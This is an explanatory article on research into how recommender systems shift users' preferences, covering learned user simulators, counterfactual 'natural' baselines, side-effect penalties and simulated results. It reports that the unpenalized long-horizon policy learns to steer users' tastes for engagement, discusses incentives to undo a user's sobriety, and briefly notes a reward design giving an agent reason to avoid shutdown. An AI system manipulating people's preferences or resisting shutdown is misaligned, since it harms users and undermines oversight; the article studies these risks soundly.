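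Once the log ends, there are no more choices to learn from, so a forecast repeats the prediction operation on its own. If the recommender keeps showing the same slate, the probability falls to 0.60 after three more steps. If a different recommender shows only political clips, and these leave tastes alone, it stays at 0.82. The two forecasts start from the same person with the same history, so the gap between them is entirely due to the recommender. (When a policy reacts to what the user picks, the forecast must also average over the possible picks, because they determine the later slates.)

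### Learning the rule from choices

Nobody knows the rule by which real people's internal states change, or even how many numbers it would take to describe such a state. The Baum-Welch algorithm, a standard method, can learn a hidden Markov model from observations alone, including both how the state changes and how it relates to the observations. Carroll and colleagues considered extending it but decided against it because, by their account, it needs the size of the hidden state in advance and assumes that the state changes linearly, and they expect people to be more complicated than that.

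They therefore leave $z_t$ out and train a neural network to go straight from a user's history to a belief about that user's next preferences:

$$P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

Normally, one trains a network like this by comparing its outputs with the right answers. Interaction logs contain no preferences, so there are no right answers to compare with. They do contain the user's next choice, and the choice model can turn a belief about preferences into a prediction of that choice:

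$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid u_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\; P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

The probability that the user picks the item is the average, over every preference the user might have, of the probability that someone with that preference would pick it, weighted by how probable the preference is.

For the user who is a politics fan with probability 0.8, facing a slate with the two clips in equal proportion, the predicted probability of the political clip is

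$$0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.27 \approx 0.64$$

The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the user's actual choice. It is about 0.45 if the user picks the political clip and about 1.02 if the user picks the match highlights. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over every step of every log.

This is enough for the network to learn the right belief about users' preferences without ever observing those preferences directly, provided that the choice model is right. Suppose that 64% of users with this kind of history pick the political clip. The belief with the lowest average loss is then 80% politics fan and 20% sports fan, with a loss of 0.65, compared with 0.69 for a 50/50 belief. If the designer had wrongly assumed $\beta = 2$, the same clicks would have led to a belief of 68% politics fan. With more than two types of user,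 several beliefs can fit the same clicks equally well.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the network produces its belief about the user's preferences before the new slate comes in, and the slate affects the result only through the choice model. The history can therefore influence the predicted choice only through the belief about preferences. An ordinary click predictor takes in the history and the new slate together and outputs click probabilities, so nothing inside it has to correspond to a preference.

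Training on many interaction histories encodes the preference dynamics in the network's weights, although the network never outputs an explicit rule of change. For example, if users who see five angry videos in a row tend to choose differently afterwards, the network can predict the sixth choice well only by adjusting its estimate of their preferences for the effect of those videos.

Many recommenders already contain something like a model of preference change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that systems trained to predict a user's next item implicitly learn how preferences change, and that reinforcement learning systems treat preferences as states that change over time. Developers use this to improve recommendations, but how the recommendations affect preferences remains unclear.

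Evidence also suggests that tastes change regularly enough for a model to learn how. In *Where To Next?*, Sanna Passino, Maystre and colleagues used data on music streaming, restaurants and films to estimate how likely people are to move from one class of items to another over time. Their model predicted behaviour better than its competitors, and they found striking regularities in how musical tastes develop. But the model forecasts only from past consumption. To compare two recommenders, a model also needs to account for what each one showed, which is why Carroll and colleagues include the slates.

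### The network and its output

Any network that can process sequences could be used to model preference change. Carroll and colleagues use a transformer, which represents each position in a sequence as a vector and repeatedly updates each vector using a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. Positions more relevant to the one being updated get more weight.

They adapted theirs from *BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a recommender built at Alibaba. Earlier systems of this type usually processed a purchase history from left to right. Sun and colleagues wanted to use information from both sides of each item, but then a network trained to predict the next item would already have that item in its input. So they replaced random items with blanks and trained the network to fill them in using the items before and after. To recommend something, the system adds a blank at the end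 of the history and fills it in.

Carroll and colleagues put a slate and a choice at each position and hide whatever the network should not use. The same design can then predict what the user will want next, by leaving a blank at the end, or estimate what the user wanted before the rest of the history, by leaving a blank at the start. Their network is very small by current standards, with two layers and two attention heads (the parts that compute the weighted averages). They trained it for 100 passes over 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, in batches of 500 and with a learning rate of 0.00003.

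BERT4Rec's last stage outputs a probability for every item in the catalogue. Carroll and colleagues need a belief about preferences instead, and its form depends on how they represent preferences. In their experiments, every item and every preference is a point on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They divide the circle into 36 bins of 10 degrees, so the sum in the choice formula runs over 36 possible preferences.

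An ordinary bell curve doesn't work well on a circle, because it treats 355° and 5° as far apart when they are only 10 degrees from each other. The von Mises distribution is roughly a bell curve wrapped around a circle:

$$f(\theta; \mu, \kappa) = \frac{e^{\kappa \cos(\theta - \mu)}}{2\pi I_0(\kappa)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre and $\kappa$ sets how tightly the probability clusters around it. At $\kappa = 0$ every direction is equally likely. The Bessel function $I_0(\kappa)$ only normalizes the total probability to 1.

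A single curve of this kind has one peak, which is often too few. Suppose that a user's history fits someone at 60° and someone at 180° equally well. A single curve would have its peak at 120°, where the user almost certainly isn't. The network therefore outputs a weighted mixture of four curves:

$$b(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\, f(\theta; \mu_i, \kappa_i)$$

Each belief is thus described by four centres, four concentrations and four weights. Several beliefs can fit the same clicks, and limiting the shapes a belief can take also helps here by ruling out many of the stranger ones.

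### Simulating a user under a new recommender

With a trained network, designers can simulate what would happen to an existing user if they switched to a new policy $\pi'$. Carroll and colleagues call this procedure Algorithm 1. It starts from the user's log up to the present step $T$ and works toward some future step $H$:

1. Feed the history into the network to get a belief about the user's next preferences.
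2. Feed the history into the new policy and draw the next slate.
3. Use the choice model to turn the belief and the slate into choice probabilities, and draw a choice at random.
4. Add the slate and the choice to the history, and return to step 1 until the run reaches step $H$.

Designers repeat the run $N$ times and average the beliefs at each future step. Each run has to draw the slate before computing the choice probabilities, because they depend on the slate, but the published listing reverses these two steps. For a user with no history, the procedure starts by drawing a slate from the new policy and a choice from the network's belief about new users in general.

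The network updates its estimate of the user from clicks that it simulated itself, but these updates cancel out when averaged over many runs. In 64% of runs, the user from the earlier example picks the political clip, and filtering raises the probability that they are a politics fan to 0.92. In the other 36%, the user picks the match highlights and the probability falls to 0.60. The average is still 0.80. If slates had no effect on tastes, the average forecast of a well-trained network would never change. If the slate turns one politics fan in ten into a sports fan, the average falls to 0.72, and this fall is the predicted shift.

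Adding each choice to the history also keeps the simulated user consistent. If a run begins with several picks of match highlights, the later choices are simulated as those of someone who probably likes sport. Carroll and colleagues describe each run as equivalent to drawing one user from the population that fits the log and then drawing that user's choices. Averaging over all logged users gives the trend for the whole platform.

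The network has to generalize to the histories the new policy will produce, which will differ from those in the training data. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be varied enough to make this possible, since they usually come from many different policies. In their simulation, they collected half of the training histories with a policy that drew slates at random from a fixed set, most of them concentrated on one kind of content. For the other half, the policy showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time and drew from the same set otherwise.

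Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues at Google (2024) tried a related approach on YouTube Music in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*. To test new ways of asking people at sign-up which artists they like, they trained models of users on logs collected under several policies, then ran the simulated users against the production system with a new method in place. They report that the simulations reliably predicted how new methods performed on the main metrics in live use. Learned models of users can therefore carry over to a policy they were not trained on. However, the simulated users had fixed tastes and only had to get through a single sign-up session, and predicting how tastes change over many sessions is harder.

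### What would have happened under another recommender

Algorithm 1 starts from the user's current preferences, which is a problem if an earlier recommender has already done harm. Suppose that, over two years, a platform has turned someone with a mild interest in politics into someone who is constantly outraged. A simulation that starts now will predict little change under a new recommender that maintains the outrage, so the new recommender will look harmless. To see the harm, designers need to know what the same person would prefer now if a different recommender had been in place from the start.

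Carroll and colleagues call this counterfactual estimation, as opposed to the forward estimation of Algorithm 1. With a known rule of change, it would take two stages. The first is smoothing, which means using the whole log to work out the user's internal state at the very beginning. The second is to run the rule forward from there under the other policy:

$$P(z_t^{\pi'} \mid s_{0:T}, x_{0:T}) = \sum_{z_0} P(z_t^{\pi'} \mid z_0)\; P(z_0 \mid s_{0:T}, x_{0:T})$$

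Without a known rule, each stage needs its own network. All three networks in the method train on observed choices by way of the choice model, and they differ in what they take in and what they predict:

| Network | Takes in | Trains by predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Future preferences | All steps so far | The next choice |
| Initial preferences | All steps after the first | The first choice |
| Counterfactual preferences | The inferred initial preferences and the steps so far | The next choice |

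The network for initial preferences cannot take in the user's first choice, because that is what it trains to predict. Its output therefore leaves out a useful piece of evidence, which Carroll and colleagues put back afterwards:

$$P(u_0 \mid s_{0:T}, x_{0:T}) \propto P(x_0 \mid s_0, u_0)\; P(u_0 \mid s_{1:T}, x_{1:T})$$

If a user's later behaviour suggests a 60% chance that they started out as a politics fan, and their first choice was the political clip, the correction raises that chance to 80%.

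The derivation assumes that the first step and the later steps are connected only through the user's initial preferences. This is an approximation, since the first slate may have changed the user. A personalized recommender adds another connection, because its later slates depend on the first click. Those slates then already contain some evidence of that click, and the correction can count it twice. Carroll and colleagues' simulated training logs don't have this second problem, because their policies chose slates without regard to clicks, but logs from a real platform would have it.

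Hsu and colleagues similarly inferred existing users' tastes at sign-up from what those users played over the following weeks, because people who have just joined a music service have no listening history. They acknowledge that the first recommendations influence what people play, but expect the influence to weaken over a longer period as users search and explore for themselves.

Logs don't contain what users would have chosen under another policy, so Carroll and colleagues train the counterfactual network to reconstruct the choices users did make. The network takes a user's inferred initial preferences and the log up to some step, and predicts the user's next choice. To do this well, it has to learn how people with given initial preferences respond to the slates they see.

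Algorithm 2 infers the user's initial preferences from the log, gives them to the counterfactual network as a fixed input, and then runs Algorithm 1 with an empty history and the other policy. The result is a belief about what this particular user would have come to prefer under that policy.

Smoothing with a known rule would recover the user's whole internal state at the start, but the learned version recovers only preferences. It therefore can't distinguish between two people who liked the same things when they joined but expected different things from the feed. This is one reason its counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate in simulation than its other estimates.

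Information may also leak in the other direction. The estimate of a user's initial preferences comes from the entire log, so it can contain information about the user's later preferences. Training rewards the network for using this information because it helps reconstruct the log. In a counterfactual run without the old recommender, the estimate could still carry some of that recommender's influence, making its effect look smaller than it was.

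Carroll and colleagues did not need all of Algorithm 2 in their experiments. Their comparison policy was a random recommender, which in their setup shows the same even mix of content at every step, whatever the user picks. Since they knew all the slates in advance, they did not have to simulate choices and trained the network to output its belief for any later step directly. Comparing against a recommender that responds to its users would require the full algorithm.

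## Measuring a shift against a baseline and penalizing it

A learned model might predict that a new recommender will shift its users' preferences from dry journalism toward sensationalized news. Whether designers should object depends on what those users would have come to prefer without the new recommender, and whether that would have been better.

There is no agreed standard for judging which effects on users' preferences are better. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which tests a different remedy in a simulated recommender, reports how far users' preferences drift but gives no ideal score for comparison because, according to the paper, designers do not really understand what good behaviour toward preferences would be.

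Carroll and colleagues compare the preference shifts each policy causes with "safe shifts", a short list of paths that users' preferences could take and that designers are willing to trust. The method therefore depends on which paths are on the list and how it measures the distance from them.

### Initial preferences and natural shifts

The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences $u_0$, held fixed at every step, so any later change in preferences counts as a shift. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, because people's tastes also change without a recommender's influence. For example, a new parent may become interested in videos about getting babies to sleep, and a penalty based on $u_0$ alone would penalize any system that recommended them.

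Their other baseline allows preferences to change. They imagine an "omniscient" user who has direct access to all the content, can take it all in, and fully controls how their preferences develop. Because no such user exists to collect data from, Carroll and colleagues substitute a recommender that fills its slates at random. They use the term "natural preference shifts" for how preferences change under this recommender.

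A random slate solves part of the problem, because no policy is selecting items that might steer the user. But the user still sees only a handful of items at a time, and the mix of content reflects the catalogue. If nine in ten videos on a platform are celebrity gossip, so are about nine in ten random recommendations. A user who would have loved the platform's few astronomy lectures may never come across one, whereas the omniscient user would know about all of them.

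A platform could therefore change the "natural" path without modifying its recommender, for example by buying thousands of gambling videos. Creators presumably also make more of whatever the existing recommender promotes, so even a random feed can reflect some of that recommender's influence. Neither problem arises in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, where the content is spread evenly around a circle.

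Random slates are only one possible neutral baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, notes that studies of social media most often compare a recommender with a reverse-chronological feed. Other studies compare it with a different recommender or with having no platform, and researchers still disagree about which comparison is best.

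The choice of baseline can determine whether a recommender is judged to have caused a shift. Suppose a user follows only football accounts, and the recommender shows them nothing but football. It has changed nothing compared with a chronological feed of those accounts, but compared with random slates, it has kept the user away from everything else on the platform.

### What the distance measures

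To compare a policy $\pi$ with a trusted path, Carroll and colleagues use this distance:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t^\pi$ is the item the user picks at step $t$, $u_t^\pi$ is what the user prefers at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what the same user would prefer on the trusted path. The formula takes the engagement the item produces and subtracts the engagement it would have produced on the trusted path. The expectation averages over everything uncertain, including the trusted path.

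On the circle from the experiments, where engagement is the cosine of the angle between item and preference, suppose a user's actual preferences point to 0° and their baseline preferences point to 90°. The distance for a single step then depends on the item they pick:

| Item | Actual engagement | Baseline engagement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | −1 |
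| 225° | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 315° | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |

The gap between the user's actual and baseline preferences is 90° in every row, yet the distance $D$ ranges from −1 to 1.41. So $D$ measures whether the user would have valued the chosen item on the trusted path, not how far the user's preferences have moved. Items at 45° and 225° both score zero, because the first suits both sets of preferences equally well and the second suits both equally badly. Even if the user's preferences had reversed, from 180° to 0°, an item at 90° would score zero.

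$D$ is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because it can be negative and can be zero when two things differ. Negative values are a problem because the formula sums $D$ over the steps, so one pick at 0° and another at 90° cancel out.

The measure tracks preference change better when users can choose freely. Someone whose preferences point to 0°, and who reliably picks their favourite from a full range of items, will pick an item at 0°. The distance for that step is then $1 - \cos\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the angle between the actual and baseline preferences. This is 0 if the two coincide, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite, so it grows with the shift, as a measure of preference change should. The measure becomes unreliable when the slate is narrow, and the recommender controls the slate. It could move a user by 90° and then keep the distance at zero for each further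 step by offering only items at 45°.

Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs. An obvious one is $1 - (u_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}$, which compares the two sets of preferences directly, regardless of what the user picked. But the paper's measure is in the same units as engagement, so the two are easy to combine in a training objective.

### The penalized objective

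Write $r$ for the actual engagement with the chosen item, $r_0$ for the engagement it would have had under the user's initial preferences, and $r_n$ for the engagement it would have had under their natural preferences. With weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ on the two penalties, the objective at each step is

$$r - \nu_1 (r - r_0) - \nu_2 (r - r_n) = (1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2)\, r + \nu_1 r_0 + \nu_2 r_n$$

The penalties have turned into a weighted average. The recommender scores well if its items suit the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues give the three terms equal weight, which means $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$. (They train on the plain sum of the terms, which is three times as large but favours the same policies.)

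The rearranged formula also shows how strong the penalties can sensibly be. If both weights are 1/2, the user's current preferences have no effect on the objective. If both are 1, actual engagement has a weight of −1, so the system is rewarded for showing people things they currently dislike.

Anyone reimplementing the method from Algorithm 3, the published listing of the training procedure, will need to correct a sign. The listing adds the distance to engagement, but the objective subtracts it. With a single baseline and the user from the table, adding the distance gives a reward of 2 for an item at 0° and −1 for an item at 90°, so training would favour departures from the trusted path. Subtracting it gives rewards of 0 and 1. This looks like a misprint, because the derivation after the listing has minus signs and the penalized policies in the experiments did move closer to the baselines.

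The objective still rewards the system for changing users. The policy cannot alter the user's initial preferences or their natural path, so $r_0$ and $r_n$ depend only on which items the user picks. But $r$, which still has a positive weight, also depends on what the user has come to like. If the baselines favour certain items, the system gains by making the user like them.

This can produce odd results when the baselines disagree. Suppose a user's initial preferences were at 0° and their natural path has reached 90°. If their actual preferences are at either point, the best item averages 0.75 across the three terms. If the recommender shifts those preferences to 45°, an item at 45° averages 0.80. The objective is therefore slightly higher when the user is on neither trusted path.

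That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a list of safe shifts, since following any path on the list ought to be acceptable. Under the formula, a recommender that kept users exactly on their natural path would still be penalized for every step away from their initial preferences. Penalizing only the distance to the nearest trusted path would be closer to the idea. Carroll and colleagues defend the sum as a hedge. They don't know how heavily to penalize a preference shift, but they are confident that the penalty shouldn't be zero, as it is in ordinary engagement training.

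### Training inside the learned simulator

Real users can't supply any of these quantities, so the training takes place in a simulation built from the three networks for future, initial and counterfactual preferences. The policy shows a simulated user an opening slate, and the simulator draws a choice. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Infer the user's initial preferences from the simulated history so far.
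2. Estimate the user's current preferences from the same history.
3. Estimate what this user would prefer by now if every slate had been random.
4. Let the policy show a new slate, and draw a choice from the model.
5. Compute the reward from the chosen item and the three sets of preferences.

Carroll and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. To keep the problem small, they allowed only six slates, each centred on a different kind of content. They also gave the policy running estimates of the user's initial, current and natural preferences, which sped up training. Each run took less than half an hour on a laptop. The same objective works for both myopic and long-horizon training, and they used $\gamma = 0.99$ for the latter.

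Training in simulation means that no real person has to use a half-trained recommender, but the policy learns to score well according to the model, even where the model is wrong. The estimate of initial preferences is a likely weak point, because it comes from a history that the policy itself produces. If the network relies too heavily on later clicks to infer what a user wanted at the start, a policy could raise its score by steering the user toward one kind of content. The resulting clicks would make it look as if the user had always wanted that content. A perfectly calibrated network would prevent this because its estimates would be right on average under any policy, but a network trained on the logs of other policies isn't guaranteed to be calibrated in this way.

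### Baselines in research on side effects

Carroll and colleagues took the idea of a baseline from research on side effects, the damage a system does while carrying out a task because its reward doesn't mention what it damages. For example, a robot that has to cross a room quickly may knock over a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such a system the reward

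$$r - \beta\, d(s; s')$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation between them and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, because each can go wrong in its own way, and they tested combinations of the two with a Q-learning agent in small grid worlds.

One possible baseline is the world as it was at the start. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer while the agent heads for a goal square. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. But the agent is penalized if the customer eats the sushi, because that irreversibly changes the world from its starting state. Under two of the three deviation measures, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt.

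Measuring against a user's initial preferences applies the same baseline to a person, so it can reward a recommender for interfering with changes that come from the user's own life. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first estimates his preferences. The best policy under those initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he later loses interest for some unrelated reason.

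Another possible baseline is how the world would be if the agent had done nothing. This solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. Natural preference shifts follow the same approach, with random slates in place of doing nothing.

In practice, using a user's natural path as the baseline only partly solves the problem. Carroll and colleagues' method works out this path from an estimate of the user's initial preferences, so it can only predict an average path for people who started with similar preferences. A new parent would have become interested in babies' sleep with any feed, or with none, but the method counts this interest as a departure from the natural path because its prediction can't account for the baby.

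*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes the baseline as what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good. Its purpose is to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. Natural preference shifts have to filter out such events and also serve as a path that designers trust. A random feed might be a reasonable guide to what a recommender has caused and still be bad for people. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing can be disastrous when a system is already driving a car on a motorway. Switching to random recommendations could likewise harm someone whose current feed is helping them stay sober.

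The deviation measures also differ. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world, compared with the baseline. It therefore penalizes an irreversible change more than one that is easy to undo. The distance $D$ does not account for reversibility. At any given step, it can penalize a passing craze as much as a permanent conversion, and the conversion receives a larger total penalty only because it lasts for more steps.

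### Undoing a change for the better

Comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of their grid worlds, a vase is moving toward the end of a conveyor belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is still penalized for it after collecting the reward. With several of the deviation measures, the agent learned to take the vase off the belt and then put it back.

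Suppose a heavy drinker who enjoys videos of pub crawls sees a recommended documentary, gives up alcohol and becomes keen on hiking. With random slates, this person would still be drinking and watching pub crawls. If hiking is at 0° and pub crawls are at 90°, the person's actual preferences are at 0° and both baselines are at 90°. With equal weights on the three terms, the best item to recommend is at 63°, closer to the old taste than to the new one, and it scores 0.75 per step. If the recommender can turn the user's preferences back to 90°, a single item maximizes all three terms and each step scores 1. A system trained for the long run therefore has an incentive to get this person drinking again, much as the other agent has an incentive to put back the vase. The objective does not include the person's meta-preference, which is what they think about having quit.

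The same arithmetic applies to someone whom a recommender has drawn into extremism, and most designers would want the system to undo that change. Lindner and colleagues therefore distinguish between desirable and undesirable offsetting. In one of their examples, an agent opens the front door on its way to the shops, and the wind may knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. They suggest that an agent should undo what it did only as a means to its task, but not the results of the task. This is hard to apply to a recommender whose only task is engagement, because the user's giving up alcohol was neither the goal nor a means to it. It would be much easier to apply to an app that exists to help people quit drinking.

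One remedy is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Every deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues tried passed the vase test with this baseline. A recommender would compare the effect of its latest slate with that of a single random one. It would then have no reason to reverse the former drinker's new interests, but it would have no reason to help the extremist either, because the extremism would already be part of the baseline. Lindner and colleagues raise the same objection with the front door example, in which the agent is penalized once for opening the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards.

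They also discuss rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose more reward by putting the vase back than by leaving it. They object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore other damage, and would give it a reason to avoid being shut down. With a recommender, designers would have to specify that sobriety is a good outcome, the kind of judgement that the list of safe shifts was meant to spare them. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the problem of offsetting was still unsolved.

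A good baseline does not guarantee good advice either. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues examine an objective that judges outcomes only by a person's natural preferences, which is the 2022 formula with $\nu_1 = 0$ and $\nu_2 = 1$. They object that it does not aim to help people improve beyond their natural path, and that it can still favour harmful influence. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who does nothing to pursue it. An AI assistant could push him to become a poet, but he would then hate being one. On his natural path he never finds this out, so his natural preferences favour every push. The distance $D$ would be negative here, because he dislikes what he would have welcomed on the natural path, so subtracting it as a penalty would raise the objective's value.

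Designers could instead forbid any departure from the natural path and let the system maximize engagement within that limit. In most of the 2024 paper's examples, the only policy that meets this limit is doing nothing.

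## The test on simulated users and its results

Real logs contain no preferences, so nobody can use them to check the method's estimates. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up at every step. These users follow a rule borrowed from economics, and the networks had to learn its effects only from slates and choices, the data a real platform would have.

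### The simulated platform

Items and preferences are directions on a circle divided into 36 bins. The directions have no fixed meaning, though Carroll and colleagues ask readers to imagine a political axis. The catalogue holds equal amounts of every kind of content. A slate is a set of proportions over the 36 bins, so the chance that a user picks a kind of item depends on both how common it is in the slate and how much the user likes it.

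All the users start with similar tastes. Their initial preferences follow a bell curve centred on 130° with a standard deviation of 20°, which puts about two-thirds of them between 110° and 150°.

The recommender has an incentive to change these users because $\beta$, which sets how closely choices follow preferences, depends on what the user currently prefers. It has a low peak of 1 at 80° and a high peak of 4 at 270°. Offered an even mix of content, a user at 80° is about 7 times as likely to pick a perfect match as its exact opposite, while for a user at 270° the ratio is nearly 3,000. The average pick is worth 0.45 to the first user and 0.86 to the second. Russell's hypothesis is therefore built into the design, because a recommender that moves its users to 270° makes them more predictable and earns nearly twice as much from the same content.

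The users also have to pick something from every slate, and they cannot leave. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a choice is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to pick nothing. Together, the two conditions probably make it easier to shift users' preferences than it would be in reality, because a recommender can show several unappealing slates in a row without losing anyone.

### Users who choose convenient preferences

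The rule for how preferences change comes from *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021). In this theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Suppose a theatre lover moves to a town where the only thing to do is hike. Adopting an outdoor person's worldview would make the hikes more enjoyable, but in the theatre lover's current worldview, a life of hiking looks like a poor one. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight this person gives to the worldview they would have later, relative to their current one.

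In the appendix to the theory, Bernheim and colleagues give the later worldview a weight of $1-\lambda$ and the present one a weight of $\lambda$. Carroll and colleagues apply the same formula to preferences. The value of switching from the present preferences $u_t$ to new ones $u'$ is

$$V(u') = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\, x^\top u_t + (1-\lambda)\, x^\top u'\right]$$

where $x$ is an item the user expects to pick next. They call $\lambda$ the flexibility parameter, but a high value makes people less flexible. Their users have $\lambda = 0.9$, so present tastes get 90% of the weight.

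For a user at 130° who expects to pick an item at 180°, keeping the same preferences has a value of 0.64, the cosine of 50°. Switching to 180° has a value of $0.9 \times 0.64 + 0.1 \times 1$, or 0.68, only slightly higher. The user then draws the next preferences at random, with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta_d V}$, where $V$ is the value of those preferences and $\beta_d$ sets how strongly the draw favours convenient ones.

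This differs from the original theory, in which people can plan many steps ahead. Bernheim and colleagues prove that some worldviews are permanent for anyone whose $\lambda$ is close enough to 1. The simulated users are closer to what the appendix calls a naif, someone who picks the best next worldview and wrongly expects to keep it forever. They also choose partly at random, so their preferences keep changing even when $\lambda$ is high.

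Carroll and colleagues mainly add a belief about future feeds to the simulated users. At first, users expect an even mix. After each slate, they expect the next one to be an exaggerated version of it, which the simulation computes by cubing the proportions and rescaling them. After a slate of 50% football, 30% music and 20% cooking, users expect 78%, 17% and 5%. This models availability bias, the tendency to overestimate whatever comes easily to mind. It also lets the recommender influence users, because filling a slate with one kind of content makes it seem convenient to them to like that content.

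As printed, the formula draws $x$ directly from the expected feed. With an even feed, items on opposite sides of the circle would cancel out, every taste would have a value of zero, and preferences would scatter at random. But in the published results, users with an even feed drift toward 80°, so $x$ is presumably the item the user would pick after adopting the new preferences, as in the original theory. On this reading, a user at 130° with an even feed assigns a value of 0.30 to moving to 80° and −0.51 to moving to 270°. Users at 270° get more out of an even feed, but a user at 130° would dislike almost everything those users pick.

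### Four policies on the true users

Carroll and colleagues trained four recommenders: a myopic one and a long-horizon one, each with and without the penalty. They call the long-horizon policies RL, for reinforcement learning. Every policy chose from the same six slates, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60° around a different centre. None of the six was the even mix, so no policy could copy the random recommender that defines the natural path.

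In the first comparison, the policies trained directly on the simulated users, and the scores were calculated exactly from the true rule for how those users' preferences change. This setup, called oracle evaluation, keeps errors in the learned model out of the results. The scores below are totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs. The first column shows actual engagement, and the next two show what the same items would have been worth under the user's initial preferences and under their natural ones.

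| Policy | Engagement | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalized myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalized RL | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

With random slates, users' preferences drift toward 80° and stay fairly spread out. The unpenalized RL policy drives them in the opposite direction and concentrates them in one part of the circle. It gets by far the most engagement, but the items its users pick would have had zero value to them under their initial preferences, and slightly negative value if their preferences had shifted naturally.

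The unpenalized myopic policy pushes users in the same direction, though less strongly. It is not rewarded for later clicks, so it has no incentive to cause this shift. This supports the argument by Carroll and colleagues that keeping recommenders short-sighted is not enough to prevent such shifts.

The researchers deliberately chose a setup in which an RL system would act on its incentive to change people, which makes the RL result less surprising. They acknowledge that real settings may differ. A news item from CITRIS, a University of California research institute with which Dragan and Russell are affiliated, omits this caveat. According to the item, the team found that some recommenders set out to manipulate people's moods and beliefs as well as their preferences, but the study involved no real recommender and did not simulate moods.

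### What the penalty costs and what it buys

The penalty works as intended, reducing the RL policy's distance from the natural path (the engagement score minus the natural score) from 8.58 to 0.71.

Engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would be huge for a commercial platform. For a platform that still trains myopically, the fairer comparison is with the unpenalized myopic policy, against which the loss is about 8%.

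The penalized RL policy also suits users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). It keeps offering what users liked before their preferences changed, and a real person might find the feed out of date. This happens because two of the objective's three terms refer to preferences the user may no longer have.

Among the myopic policies, the penalized version did better than the unpenalized one on every measure, including engagement. This was probably luck, since a myopic policy doesn't plan for its long-term effects on users, and Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour "somewhat arbitrary". The standard errors are all below 0.1, but they cover only the variation between runs of a finished policy, so training the policies again might give a different result.

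In the paper's headline figures, the RL policy's sum is 35% worse than the myopic policy's, which is 40% worse than the penalized RL policy's. But the penalized policies were trained to maximize this sum. A high sum therefore shows that the training worked and that a policy could stay close to the baselines without giving up most of the engagement. It doesn't show that the users were better off, and the simulation has no independent standard for that. For instance, the simulated users have no meta-preferences, so there is no way to check whether they would object to how their preferences changed.

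Penalized RL ranks first even when the three terms are weighted unequally, as long as each baseline gets at least 23% as much weight as current engagement. Unpenalized RL ranks first only if each baseline gets less than about 16% as much.

The comparison would be more informative if it included the random recommender, but its score has a rough upper limit. A user with a $\beta$ of 1 or less gets at most 0.45 from an even slate, whichever set of preferences is used to value the pick. Over ten steps, the length of the simulated logs, the three terms could total at most about 13.4. If natural drift keeps most users in the part of the circle where $\beta$ is 1 or less, penalized RL does better than random recommendations would, even by the standard that random recommendations define.

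### Scoring the policies with the learned model

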